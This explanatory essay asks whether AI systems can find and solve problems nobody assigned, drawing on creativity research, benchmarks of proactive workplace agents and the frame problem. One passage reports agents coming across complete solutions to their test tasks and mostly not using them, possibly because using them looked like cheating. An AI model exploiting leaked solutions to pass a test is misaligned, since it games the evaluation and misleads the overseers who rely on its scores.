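# Could AI tackle problems it was not asked to solve?

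## What it would mean to tackle a problem nobody assigned

Problem finding means discovering and formulating a problem, rather than solving one that somebody has already formulated. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have mostly done the solving. A person gives the system an *assigned goal*, and the system looks for a way to reach it. An *unassigned problem* is one that no instruction to the system named or described. To find and solve such problems, a system would have to notice that something is wrong, judge whether it matters, work out what people want when they have not said so, pose new questions, know its own abilities and circumstances, and decide to act. In the 1960s, psychologists were already observing how people find problems, and some of the vocabulary comes from their work.

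### The meeting and the missing approval

Suppose a manager asks a software assistant with access to the company's calendars and messages to find an hour next week for a meeting with a supplier. While looking, the assistant finds a colleague's message from Tuesday saying that the finance director approved the budget on a call. It also sees that the purchasing system still lists that budget request as awaiting approval, and that the supplier's quoted price holds until Friday. Nobody has connected these facts. The order is about to miss its deadline because the purchasing department is waiting for a record of the approval, which nobody has made. The manager asked only for a meeting, so nobody has asked the assistant to deal with the order.

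An assistant of this sort would run on a *language model*, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and to reason. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an *agent* when a program runs it in a loop with tools, which let it take actions and see their results. For example, the model writes a request to search the calendar, the program runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The software around the model, which supplies its inputs, memory and tools, is called the *harness*. The harness limits what the assistant can find. If it passes on only the calendars, even a very capable model won't discover the missing approval. If it starts the model only when the manager sends a message, the assistant won't look for problems between messages.

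People use phrases like "acting on its own initiative" for at least four different things that the assistant might do.

An AI might fill in an *unstated step*. If a manager asks it to book a meeting with a supplier but doesn't mention that the supplier works in another time zone, an assistant that books the meeting for the middle of the supplier's night has failed at the assigned task. Allowing for the time zone is therefore ordinary competence.

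The missing approval is an *unstated problem in the user's interest*. The assistant could ignore it and still book the meeting correctly, but the manager would clearly want to know about it. A rough way to tell such a problem from part of the assigned task is to ask whether the assigned goal fails if the system ignores it. The test doesn't always give a clear answer. If the meeting is about this order, holding it next week, after the price has lapsed, would defeat much of its purpose, and the manager might reasonably complain that the approval was part of the job.

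If the company instead connects the assistant to its messages and gives it no instructions, the assistant has to work with an *inferred goal*. An unrecorded approval is a problem only for someone who wants the order to go through. The assistant would therefore have to work out from the messages who wants what, and whose wishes count, before it could identify anything in them as a problem.

Finally, the assistant might take up a *self-chosen project*, in which the standard for what is worth doing comes from the assistant itself. For example, it spends the night on a question in number theory because something in its own workings leads it there, although nobody at the company wants the answer, openly or otherwise. A large project is not necessarily self-chosen. An assistant that redesigns the whole approval process because the company keeps losing approvals is acting boldly, but still in the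 company's interest.

Evidence about one of these abilities is of little use in judging the others. An assistant could be excellent at filling in steps its instructions leave out but useless without any instructions, and one that reliably notices missing approvals might have no projects of its own.

A *standing instruction*, such as "let me know about anything that could cause us trouble", is a general instruction to look for problems or choose an activity, without naming a particular problem. It blurs the line between asked and unasked. If the manager has given such an instruction, the manager has assigned the search, but the missing approval is still an unassigned problem because no instruction named or described it. A more specific instruction, such as "watch for purchase requests that have got stuck", describes the kind of problem and leaves only the instance open, while "check whether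 the director has approved this request" specifies the problem completely. Anyone who tests whether a system can discover hidden problems has to choose how specific the instructions will be, and the choice affects what a good score means. Training a model to be helpful in general blurs the line further, because it works much like a standing instruction that never appears in the conversation.

People often work under standing instructions. An auditor who uncovers a fraud was hired to look for fraud, and nobody thinks less of the discovery for that. *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates* (Sabbah and Li, 2025) divides problem finding into problem discovery and problem definition, and an assistant told to look for trouble must still do both. It must discover that the colleague's message and the purchasing entry conflict, then define the problem, which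 affects which remedy it chooses. If the problem is "the order is late", the obvious move is to ask the supplier for more time, but if it is "the approval is not on record", one written line from the director is enough.

### Presented and discovered problems

Jacob Getzels, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, distinguished *presented problems* from *discovered problems*, and much later research builds on this distinction. In a presented problem, the problem, the method and the solution are all known, and the solver need only take the right steps, as in a school exercise in long division. In a discovered problem, nobody has yet formulated the problem, and the method and even what a good answer would look like are unknown. These are the two ends of a scale, and most situations fall somewhere between them, depending on how much of the problem is given at the start, how much of the method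 is already known, and how widely people agree on what would count as a good solution.

Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, then a doctoral student at Chicago, turned this into an experiment at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. They published the main result in a 1971 paper, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014). Thirty-one male third- and fourth-year students came one at a time into a studio with two tables. One table held 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a velvet hat and a polished gear shift. Each student arranged whichever objects he liked on the empty table and drew until he considered the drawing finished, while an observer took notes and photographs. Afterwards, 23 of the 31 said the process differed little, if at all, from how they usually worked.

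The researchers scored what each student did before he began to draw. The score for problem formulation combined the number of objects he handled, how unusual his choices were compared with those of the other students, and how thoroughly he explored the objects. For thoroughness, carrying objects from one table to the other scored lowest, feeling their weight or texture scored higher, and experimenting with them, for instance by looking through a lens or folding the hat into new shapes, scored higher still. A separate score for the drawing itself covered how late its final structure emerged, whether the student changed materials or rearranged the objects, and how far he departed from the arrangement in front of him. Five well-known artists and critics, who did not know who had made each drawing, rated the drawings for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value.

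Students who explored more before drawing made drawings that the critics found more original. The correlation between the problem-formulation score and originality was 0.54, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.40 for overall value and 0.28 for craftsmanship, but the 0.28 is not statistically significant in a group this small. The score for what students did while drawing also correlated with originality, but less strongly, at 0.38. We would expect this pattern if finding a problem and executing a solution are partly separate skills.

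The study was small, and the critics whose ratings it relied on agreed only weakly (0.31 for originality, where 1 would be perfect agreement), although their combined ratings were more reliable. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi warned that handling many objects does not cause originality, and that the result might hold only in a culture that prizes originality. Csikszentmihalyi's later account also makes the results sound clearer than they were. As an example of the measures, his introduction to the collected papers gives the finding that experts preferred drawings whose final form bore no resemblance to how they started. The closest measure in the 1971 paper, the share of drawing time that passed before the final structure appeared in the photographs, had practically no relation to originality (0.08) or overall value (0.09).

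The students' later careers are suggestive but harder to interpret. In *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, the creativity researcher Keith Sawyer writes that the researchers traced 27 of the students five years after graduation and found that the problem finders were far more successful as artists. Of the 11 who had shown the least problem finding, eight had left art. Sawyer, whose doctoral adviser was Csikszentmihalyi, also writes that each student had only one hour to draw, but according to the 1971 paper there was no time limit. The difference matters because students with a deadline would have less time to draw if they spent longer exploring.

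An 18-year follow-up of the school's former students troubled Csikszentmihalyi. Some of the most promising were selling real estate, teaching or remodelling houses, and one had a thriving plumbing business. Women at the school had outscored the men on the creativity tests, yet none of them had become known professionally, while at least half a dozen of the men were getting established. He concluded that individuals alone cannot explain creative success, because teachers, critics and curators decide which new work a culture keeps. Similarly, a person or a machine can propose a problem, but others will help decide whether it was worth finding.

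Later research supports a link between problem finding and creativity, though a weaker one than the art students showed. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*, pooled 40 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about 5% here, compared with 29% for problem formulation and originality in the 1971 study. Abdulla also cites a 1976 study by Bouchard and Drauden that used a similar method but found a negative relationship between problem formulation and problem solving. So problem finding looks like a real and distinct part of creative work, but the art-student study alone probably overstates how much it accounts for.

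The researchers told the students to make a still life and supplied the objects, so the students discovered a visual problem within somebody else's assignment. In this respect, they were more like an AI assistant with a standing instruction than one with a project of its own.

### Is finding a problem just another problem to solve?

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Herbert Simon argued that scientific discovery is problem solving. Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics, had helped create BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws from data. He thought a scientist who needs a research topic has a problem like any other and approaches it with ordinary rules of thumb, such as watching for results that violate expectations. One of his examples was the biochemist Hans Krebs, whose problem was to design a research programme when he took up a new academic post.

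Csikszentmihalyi replied in 1988 that BACON found regularities only in data that its programmers had selected because they contained regularities, and only with methods that the programmers had supplied. A bright high-school student given the same data and methods could repeat the great discoveries, he argued, but nobody would call the student creative. In his terms, Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. To do more than this, a computer would have to choose, from a mass of vague concerns, some that it could formulate as solvable problems, and rank problems by interest and importance. It would also have to develop its own methods, and be able to override its programs and refuse a problem that it did not care to work on.

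Simon and Csikszentmihalyi each have a point, as the office assistant example shows. Someone could tell a program to compare every message with every entry in the purchasing system and list all contradictions. That is a presented problem, and an ordinary search would turn up the missing approval. To this extent Simon is right that a machine can search for problems much as it searches for solutions. But the list might run to hundreds of items, most of them harmless slips, and somebody would still have to see that the missing approval puts an order at risk by Friday. Simon could answer that ranking the list is one more problem to solve, but someone would have to supply the standard for the ranking, and Csikszentmihalyi thought BACON lacked a source for such a standard. He also demanded that the computer be able to refuse work, but an assistant could find the missing approval and see why it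 matters without being free to refuse anything.

### Three kinds of problem posing

Choe and Mann (2012), of Texas A&M University, made the same complaint in computer science in a short position paper, *From Problem Solving to Problem Posing*. They argued that AI and machine learning had become very good at solving problems, but that human designers still formulated them. The algorithms did not question those problems or come up with new ones, and Choe and Mann thought this was the main obstacle to truly autonomous agents.

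They were strict about what would count as an exception. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, phrased its output as questions, but it was answering clues. Another team had built robots that asked their human teachers questions, but only of three fixed types, so the robots mostly chose when to ask each type. Active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples it learns from, did not qualify in the strict sense either.

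Choe and Mann then describe three things an agent might do. It might recognise that an event around it is a problem, such as a stove on fire. They expected this to be the easiest place to start. It might question a problem it already has, checking whether it rests on false or unrealistic assumptions and reformulating it if so. Or, given an overarching goal, it might pose problems that lead gradually towards it. They distinguish this from ordinary planning, which breaks a task into smaller tasks of the same kind, because the problems an agent poses can be of quite different kinds.

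The office assistant could do all of these. Noticing the missing approval is like noticing the stove, except that the problem isn't in plain sight and its signs are in three separate places. Questioning the problem would mean asking whether the manager needs the meeting, if its purpose is to settle a purchase the director has already approved. And if the company's larger goal is to stop losing orders, the assistant might pose a problem about how people record decisions they make on calls, which has little to do with scheduling.

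Choe and Mann ran no experiments, and they left open the question of how to measure how good a posed problem is. This gap affects their whole scheme. A burning stove is a problem because people want the kitchen to survive, and even the most ambitious kind of problem posing they describe takes the overarching goal as given. Their agent could therefore find unstated problems, and perhaps pose quite original ones, without ever choosing its own project.

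Language models have since made the proposal less speculative. Sabbah and Li argue that the models can widen the search for problems and suggest other ways to frame them, which helps people who settle too early on a familiar description. They also note that the models can be biased, fabricate output and handle loosely structured problems poorly, and they want human judgement to stay in the process. Their paper is conceptual, with two illustrative cases, so it gives reasons to expect such help but does not measure it. They add that little research had examined the matter.

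### Generality, self-direction and awareness

A system that found and solved unassigned problems of every sort would need two properties that are easy to confuse. *Generality* is the breadth of problems a system can handle. *Self-direction* is the degree to which the system, rather than a person, chooses what it works on. A language model that answers questions about contract law, organic chemistry and bread baking, but only when someone asks, is high in generality and low in self-direction. A program that chooses which corner of a simulated maze to explore next, based on where it has been learning fastest, is high in self-direction but low in generality, because it can do nothing outside the maze.

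Generality and self-direction can change independently, so progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the other. A model may solve harder problems in more fields every year while people still choose every problem. Self-direction can also increase without any change in the model. If an engineer adds a timer to the harness that starts the office assistant every hour with the instruction to find something useful to do, the assistant will choose more of its own work than before. Generality does help the assistant choose well, since an assistant that knows nothing about purchasing will not see why an unrecorded approval matters.

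The word "awareness" is similarly ambiguous. *Functional awareness* means having information about oneself or the world and using it to guide behaviour, whether or not one feels anything. The assistant has some functional awareness if it registers that the order is at risk and that it has no permission to change the purchasing record, and therefore writes to the manager instead of trying to change the record. An outside observer can test for this by changing the facts, for example by granting the permission, and seeing whether the assistant's behaviour changes to match.

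*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, meaning there is something it is like to be the system. A person who discovers the missing approval on a Thursday evening may feel a jolt of alarm. Theories of consciousness disagree about whether the assistant could feel anything, and sending the right message to the manager does not settle the question. The message can be right whether or not the assistant feels anything, so a claim that a system is aware enough to notice problems is, on its face, a claim about functional awareness. Someone who holds that noticing also requires experience needs a further argument.

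## Noticing problems that no one has pointed out

To deal with a problem no one has pointed out, an assistant has to search everything it can read for the few items that matter, identify what is wrong, and choose an action that would resolve it. A failure at any of these steps leaves the problem unresolved, so the outcome alone doesn't show which step failed. Researchers have therefore started to score the steps separately, mostly in invented offices where they planted the problems themselves and so know what is wrong.

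### One problem among 79 documents

*Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) introduced PROBE, a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) of 1,000 synthetic workplaces. To make each one, language models started from a real LinkedIn profile and invented a working life around it, with colleagues, clients, priorities and recurring frustrations. They then wrote about 79 emails, calendar entries and documents, totaling roughly 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Some of these items contain evidence of one hidden problem, called a bottleneck, and the rest are distractors that look like ordinary and possibly important work. The model being tested gets these items and a list of about 25 actions, only one of which resolves the problem.

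In one of the workplaces, a corporate finance manager needs data from an outside firm for a valuation report that a committee will review on Monday. The firm has sent the data in a file format that doesn't suit the report. The manager asked the IT department to convert it three days ago, but nobody has replied. His list of possible actions includes escalating an unresolved support ticket, writing a sector briefing and enrolling his team in annual training.

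PROBE scores search by comparing the documents the model names as evidence with the real evidence. *Precision* is the share of named documents that are real evidence, and *recall* is the share of the real evidence that the model names. The *F1 score* combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

For identification, a model earns nothing unless it correctly states who is held up, who is holding them up, which piece of work is stuck, and why. It earns half a point if it gets these right but a lesser detail wrong, such as the deadline, and a full point if everything is correct. For resolution, the wrong action earns nothing. The right action earns full marks, half marks or nothing, depending on how many of the critical details the model supplies, such as the recipient of a message. Another language model marks the identification and the details of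 the action. In a check on 100 answers, it agreed with human markers 81% of the time, while two human markers agreed with each other 85% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5 was the best at search, with a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.65. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had similar precision (0.68) but missed more of the evidence (recall 0.41, F1 0.51). Even so, GPT-5 scored 0.42 for identification and Claude 0.43, and both scored 0.40 for resolution. Pasternak and colleagues describe the resolution score as 40% success, but it is an average that includes half marks, so each model may have completely resolved fewer than 40% of the problems.

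Oddly, Claude found less of the evidence than GPT-5 but identified problems just as well. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini is a more extreme case, scoring 0.19 at search, 0.42 at identification and 0.20 at resolution. The researchers think some models reach a plausible diagnosis by reasoning freely instead of relying on the evidence, and then lack the facts they need to act on it. Part of the gap may also come from how search was scored. The models had all the documents in their input, and the search score measures which ones they listed as evidence, so a model could have used a document without listing it.

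When GPT-5 misidentified a problem, it got the root cause wrong 72% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 65% of the time. They often named the wrong person as well (61% and 47%). In the finance manager's case, a model making the first kind of error might see that the report is at risk but not that an unanswered support ticket is the reason. The models had less trouble choosing from the list of actions. When they identified a problem but failed to resolve it, they had picked the wrong action only about a tenth of the time. Usually they had left out or garbled the details.

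The results were far worse when agents had to look for documents with search tools. Three common agent designs, all running on GPT-5-mini, could search the documents by meaning or with database queries. Their search F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.25, and none scored above 0.02 for identification. With every document in its input, GPT-5-mini had performed about as well as GPT-5. A search tool needs a query, and it is hard to write one for a problem you don't know exists. This matters outside the benchmark because an organisation's full archive won't fit into a model's input.

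Extra documents also lowered the scores of the models that could read everything. GPT-5 and the two Claude models scored about the same with 50 distractors, but with 100, F1 was 0.377 for GPT-5, 0.293 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.256 for Claude Sonnet 4.

PROBE's search scores can depend on which model wrote the documents, a weakness that any test made from synthetic documents could share. In a side experiment with 53 workplaces per version, GPT-5 scored 0.95 at search when GPT-5-mini had written the documents, but only 0.56 when Claude Sonnet 4 had written them. Models seem to find evidence more easily in text written by related models. The full benchmark mixes documents from three models to reduce this effect, but GPT-4.1 was the main one, so part of GPT-5's lead over Claude at search may come from familiarity with a related model's writing.

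### What the human check can tell us

Three people with degrees in mathematics or computer science also tried PROBE, on 25 problems each. Reading 108,000 tokens for every problem would have taken far too long, so the researchers removed all the distractors and summarised the evidence, which left about 1,000 tokens per problem. On this shortened version, the three people averaged 0.71 for identification and 0.67 for resolution, well above the models' scores on the full version.

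The people worked from short summaries, which removed the search step and about 99% of the reading. For a fair comparison, models would need to work from the same summaries, or people would need to work through the full 79 documents. The check suggests that people can recognise the problems once somebody has gathered the evidence, though not all equally well. One of the three scored only 0.46 for identification, close to GPT-5's score on the full-length version.

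### Several problems at once

*TIDE* (2026), from researchers at the South Korean university KAIST, deals with workspaces that have several hidden problems, where nobody knows how many there are. One of its examples is a spoken budget approval that nobody has written down, much like the one in the scheduling assistant's case.

The simplest approach is *single-pass discovery*, in which the model reads everything once and lists whatever is wrong. According to *TIDE*, the model commits to its first hypotheses and does not go back to the documents, so obvious problems crowd out subtle ones. Suppose a workspace contains an angry email from a client about a missed deadline and two copies of a report with conflicting figures, both due to go into the same review. The missed deadline is easy to find because the client complains about it directly. The model can find the conflicting figures only by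 comparing the two files, which it is unlikely to do once it has listed other problems.

TIDE replaces the single pass with repeated rounds. In each round, the model rereads the documents along with a list of the problems it has already found, and looks for new ones. These are added to the list, so what the model finds in one round affects what it finds in the next. The process stops when the model finds nothing new in a round or reaches the limit, which was ten rounds for offices and three for software.

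Ten separate agents did not do as well, because they mostly found the same obvious problems. With GPT-5 mini, ten parallel agents found less than TIDE did with two calls to the model. Telling each agent to look for problems the others would miss helped somewhat, but in the offices the agents still did worse than a single pass. An agent with this instruction has to guess what the others have found, whereas TIDE gives the model a list of what has already been found.

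TIDE also gives the model *templates*, short descriptions of kinds of problems. A language model writes them in advance from solved cases, leaving out details specific to each case. Each template has a name, a general pattern, and a series of clues to look for and connect. The template for conflicting reports has the model find a piece of work and its source, look for copies of the source that disagree, and then connect the conflict to a deadline and to the person who can settle it.

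The researchers tested the method on 30 synthetic workspaces, which they built by extending PROBE so that each contained four to six problems, and on 20 snapshots of real open-source software. The snapshots contained 146 bugs that users had reported and developers later fixed. The main measure is *coverage*. To calculate it for identification, the researchers paired each real problem with the model's best-matching report, scored how well the report described the problem, and averaged the scores over all the real problems. The table gives identification coverage out of 100.

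| Model | Offices: single pass | Offices: parallel agents | Offices: rounds and templates | Software: single pass | Software: parallel agents | Software: rounds and templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 47.85 | 27.24 | 67.64 | 11.15 | 10.19 | 17.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.99 | 38.98 | 70.11 | 13.34 | 14.71 | 21.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.53 | 18.04 | 35.77 | 9.86 | 7.96 | 14.50 |
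| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 32.44 | 31.04 | 50.50 | 5.34 | 6.58 | 9.60 |

With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, coverage rose from 42.99 to 70.11 in the offices and from 13.34 to 21.93 in the software, though coverage of real bugs remained low. Models made no prediction when a workspace was too long for their input, which may explain some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's low office scores. With GPT-5 mini, TIDE cost about 44 cents per workspace, compared with 5 cents for a single pass, but the parallel agents cost just as much as TIDE.

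Repeated rounds and templates had different effects in the two settings. In the offices, rounds without templates raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 47.85 to 65.88, and templates added less than two points. In the software, rounds alone helped the model locate faulty code and propose fixes, but they left identification coverage slightly lower than a single pass (10.58 against 11.15), so the whole improvement in identification came from the templates. One plausible reason is that office problems show up in ordinary language, like a deadline or an unanswered request, so a model that keeps rereading will eventually come across them, whereas a reader may miss a bug if they don't know that kind of mistake.

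In one case, the useful template described a variable that a program sets only under certain conditions and otherwise leaves unset. The template came from a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, and helped the model find a bug in mlxtend, a machine-learning library. A function in mlxtend crashed when users supplied their own scoring method, although its documentation said they could. When the researchers removed every template that came from a project in the test, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell only from 17.29 to 16.28. The templates therefore seem to contain general knowledge about bugs, not just facts about particular projects.

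### Information the user never mentions

People also leave things out when they do make a request. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who wants to change the boots in an order to size 8. The customer gives a name and ZIP code but can't remember the order number or email address. In the paper's test, an untrained agent asked for the missing details sixteen times and never changed the boots. A trained one used the name and ZIP code to look up the account, found the order there, and then found size-8 boots in the same material.

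The researchers distinguish two kinds of proactivity. *Horizontal proactivity* means pursuing unstated information that the current situation already points to, such as the customer's account. *Vertical proactivity* means pursuing a need that only earlier findings reveal, as when the account leads to the order and the order leads to the boots. To measure both, they use a *need graph*, which lists the pieces of evidence a task requires and links two of them when an agent must find one before it can name the other. A program can then score an agent from the record of its questions, without using a language model as judge.

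They used such graphs to train a small language model to ask better questions. At some point in a task, they sampled eight possible next questions, let the agent continue from each one to the end, and trained the model mainly to prefer questions that led to the complete evidence sooner. On three sets of questions that require several lookups, the trained model found more of the required evidence than the untrained model when both asked the same number of questions (89.5% against 78.3%, 85.5% against 78.4%, and 93.1% against 88.2%).

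The extra evidence did not detectably improve the final answers. On MuSiQue, the set with the longest chains of lookups, the answer score rose from 41.1 to 43.6. Levy and colleagues calculated that the additional evidence should have raised the score by about 4.3 points, but their sample was only large enough to detect a gain of 4.7, so the study may have missed a real benefit. Training also taught the model what to ask more successfully than when to stop. On another set, StrategyQA, the trained model often stopped before it had found the evidence that the answer depended on.

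The results were better in a customer-service test with a simulated customer. Success on retail tasks rose from 13% to 34% with one version of the prompt and from 12% to 32% with another. The test included only 25 retail tasks, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

Most of this is about unstated steps, such as finding the order, which the agent must do before it can change the boots. The study is good evidence that models can learn to work out the steps of a task without being told them, but someone still gave the agent its goal.

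It can also be hard to tell from a finished task whether the AI or the user noticed what was needed. In *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, a simulated user eventually spells out every requirement that the assistant has failed to uncover. A passive assistant can then still do well on the finished work, so the test scores the discovery of requirements separately.

### False alarms

Every workplace in PROBE and every workspace in TIDE contains at least one problem, so neither test can measure how often a model would report a problem in an office where nothing is wrong. TIDE's F1 score also leaves out any report that matches no known problem, so inventing problems doesn't lower it. The researchers did measure precision separately for GPT-5 mini in the offices, and found that the templates improved it in every round.

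*Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026), a study of assistants that operate apps on a user's behalf, shows how misleading F1 can be. Of its 315 situations, 215 call for a suggestion and 100 do not. An assistant that always makes a suggestion raises false alarms in all 100, but its recall is 100% and its precision is 68.3% (215/315), so its F1 is 81.1. One small model using the study's own method had almost the same F1, 81.0, but raised false alarms in only 36 of the 100.

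Published false-alarm rates are hard to compare, partly because researchers use the term for different quantities. In that study it means the share of uneventful situations in which the assistant spoke up. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), it means the share of the assistant's suggestions that a judge rejected. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, caught 98% of the occasions for help, but the judge rejected 52% of its suggestions. *PRISM* (2026) describes a training method that reduced the rate from about 50% in an earlier specialised model to 23%, with little change in recall (the share of occasions for help that a model catches). So a model can notice problems without raising so many false alarms.

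The difficulty grows with the amount of material. Suppose each harmless item has an independent 1% chance of setting off a warning. An assistant that checks 79 items will raise at least one false alarm about 55% of the time, and one that checks 1,000 items almost certainly will. It can require stronger signs before it raises an alarm, but then it will miss real problems whose signs are weak. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) analyses this trade-off for assistants that search their stored memories for things worth a reminder. At a fixed false-alarm rate, the share of useful memories they can catch shrinks as the store grows.

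*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in situations where saying nothing can be the right answer. It placed ten models in simulated personal lives, with email, calendars, databases and files, and paused events at various moments to see what each model would do. Twenty trained annotators judged 8,000 responses, accepting 72.9% of those from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 69.8% from Claude Opus 5.5. These percentages can't be compared with PROBE's scores because they also depend on whether the timing and scope of the help were appropriate.

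The strongest models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, each stayed silent when they should have helped in about 7% of responses and stepped in too early to be useful in about 11%. Of all the responses that annotators rejected, 61% were premature or went too far. Counting only missed problems can make a model that almost never stays silent look very attentive. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, missed problems through silence in only 0.13% of responses but stepped in too early in 28%.

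Reading the evidence seems to help here too. When a model only drew the user's attention to something, annotators accepted 59% of its messages if it had opened relevant, non-empty records or files, and 41% if it had not. The difference shrank to about nine percentage points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moments and adjusted for differences between models.

### Looking because somebody said to look

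These tests mostly measure how well a model detects problems when it has already been told to look for them. The office prompt in *TIDE* tells the model that it is a proactive agent, defines a bottleneck, describes the user's priorities and pain points, lists the available actions, and instructs the model to find a problem "without prior prompting". The model still has to identify the specific problem itself, but the prompt supplies much of the standard for what counts as one.

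The templates narrow the search further because they describe kinds of problem that somebody has already solved. The office results without templates are therefore better evidence of general noticing, and they were nearly as good as those with templates. The software results look less impressive because GPT-5 mini identified bugs better than in its single pass only when it had descriptions of known kinds of bug, though the prompt also allowed it to report bugs that fit no template.

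Researchers can test whether a model notices problems without telling it to look for them. *ProactBench* (2026) shows the assistant only an ordinary conversation. In one example, a user asks what usually goes into a design review package for a small streetscape project and mentions in passing that the coordinator is absent. A good answer would point out that nobody may be responsible for the schedule. Nothing in the prompt suggests that it tests anything except knowledge of design reviews. Even so, the model's training to be helpful may act as a standing instruction to look for such problems.

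*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they come across something useful that they weren't expecting. The test environments contained complete solutions to the agents' assigned tasks. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, they came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, where they operate apps, they saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in more than 90% of attempts but used the command in fewer than 7%.

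Engländer and colleagues interpret this as a lack of curiosity about the environment, meaning that the agents fetch the information they expect to need but don't change their plans when they find something else. Some models may also have recognised the solution and left it alone because using it looked like cheating, and the rates alone can't rule this out. The available tools, the amount of computation and the training data all affected how often agents followed up such discoveries, and the settings in which they did so most often also gave the best results on the original tasks. Even with those settings, in most trials the agents ignored the solutions they had found.

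## Judging what matters in an open world

PROBE sets in advance what counts as a problem and how much material a model has to read. In a real company, nobody sets these limits. The office assistant can read thousands of messages, and it has learned a great deal in training about purchasing, shipping, public holidays and good manners. Almost none of this bears on whether one order will go through by Friday. To find the missing approval, the assistant has to bring together the few facts that matter without first examining all the others. Philosophers call the question of how any reasoner could do this the *frame problem*, and some think no machine will ever solve it in general.

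### The frame problem in logic

AI pioneers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the original, narrower version of the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a program to work out the results of actions by logical deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the difficulty with two rules: painting an object gives it the colour of the paint, and moving an object to a place puts it there. Suppose that object A is red and in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. We would expect A to be blue and in the garden, but a program with only these rules can deduce only that A is in the garden, because the rules allow for the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

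The obvious fix is to add rules that state what each action does not change, which logicians call *frame axioms*. One rule would state that moving an object does not change its colour, and another that painting it does not change its position. This works, but because most actions leave most properties unchanged, a program with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these rules. A robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000.

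It would be better to have one general default, that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. This default has to allow for exceptions that nobody has listed. If someone moves the object into a pot of paint, its colour does change, and the program has to withdraw the conclusion that it stayed the same. Classical logic can't express such a default because it is *monotonic*, meaning that a new premise never removes an old conclusion. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which it can. This was difficult, partly because simple versions gave absurd results in simple stories, but the Encyclopedia entry treats the technical problem as more or less solved.

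### Dennett's robots

A robot with a logic of defaults still needs a way to decide which of its many beliefs to consult before it acts. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett explained this wider problem with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, has one task, to fend for itself. Its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 plans to pull the wagon out of the room and does so before the bomb goes off, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but it had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

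The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. Every action has endless true but useless consequences, so a faster processor would only have let R1D1 deduce more of them.

The last robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications. The bomb then goes off. R2D1 has to derive and examine an implication before it can label it, so the labelling adds to the work it was meant to save. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky on the same difficulty in logic. Axioms only permit conclusions,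 so adding axioms about relevance leaves the unwanted conclusions in place and adds new ones about their irrelevance. A robot needs a way to ignore most of what it knows without considering it first.

More accurate knowledge would not save the robots. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. The wagon's wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864, the room will contain no live elephants with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. R1D1 still has to pick out the fact about the bomb in time. A reasoner could believe exactly what it should and still fail to use the right belief when it needs it, so Dennett separates the frame problem from the problem of induction, which concerns what to believe given the evidence.

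Programmers have often had robots update only the facts that an action directly concerns and leave the rest unchanged. If such a robot takes a cup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, it updates the cup's location but still believes the spoon is in the cupboard, which is the mistake R1 made. Which facts are relevant also depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while one cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is clear. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that using rules to specify which facts matter in each context would lead to a regress. To apply such a rule, a robot would have to recognise its context from the relevant features of the situation, but to know which features were relevant, it would first have to recognise a broader context.

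People constantly judge what matters without noticing. Dennett borrows McCarthy's example of a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone who hears the puzzle suggests walking upstream to a bridge, since nobody said there wasn't one. If you rule out bridges, he suggests a helicopter. If you tell him the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak. No list could rule out every such possibility, yet most people assume from the start that there is no bridge and that the boat floats. An assistant without this ability would never finish booking a meeting, because it could always think of one more thing that might go wrong.

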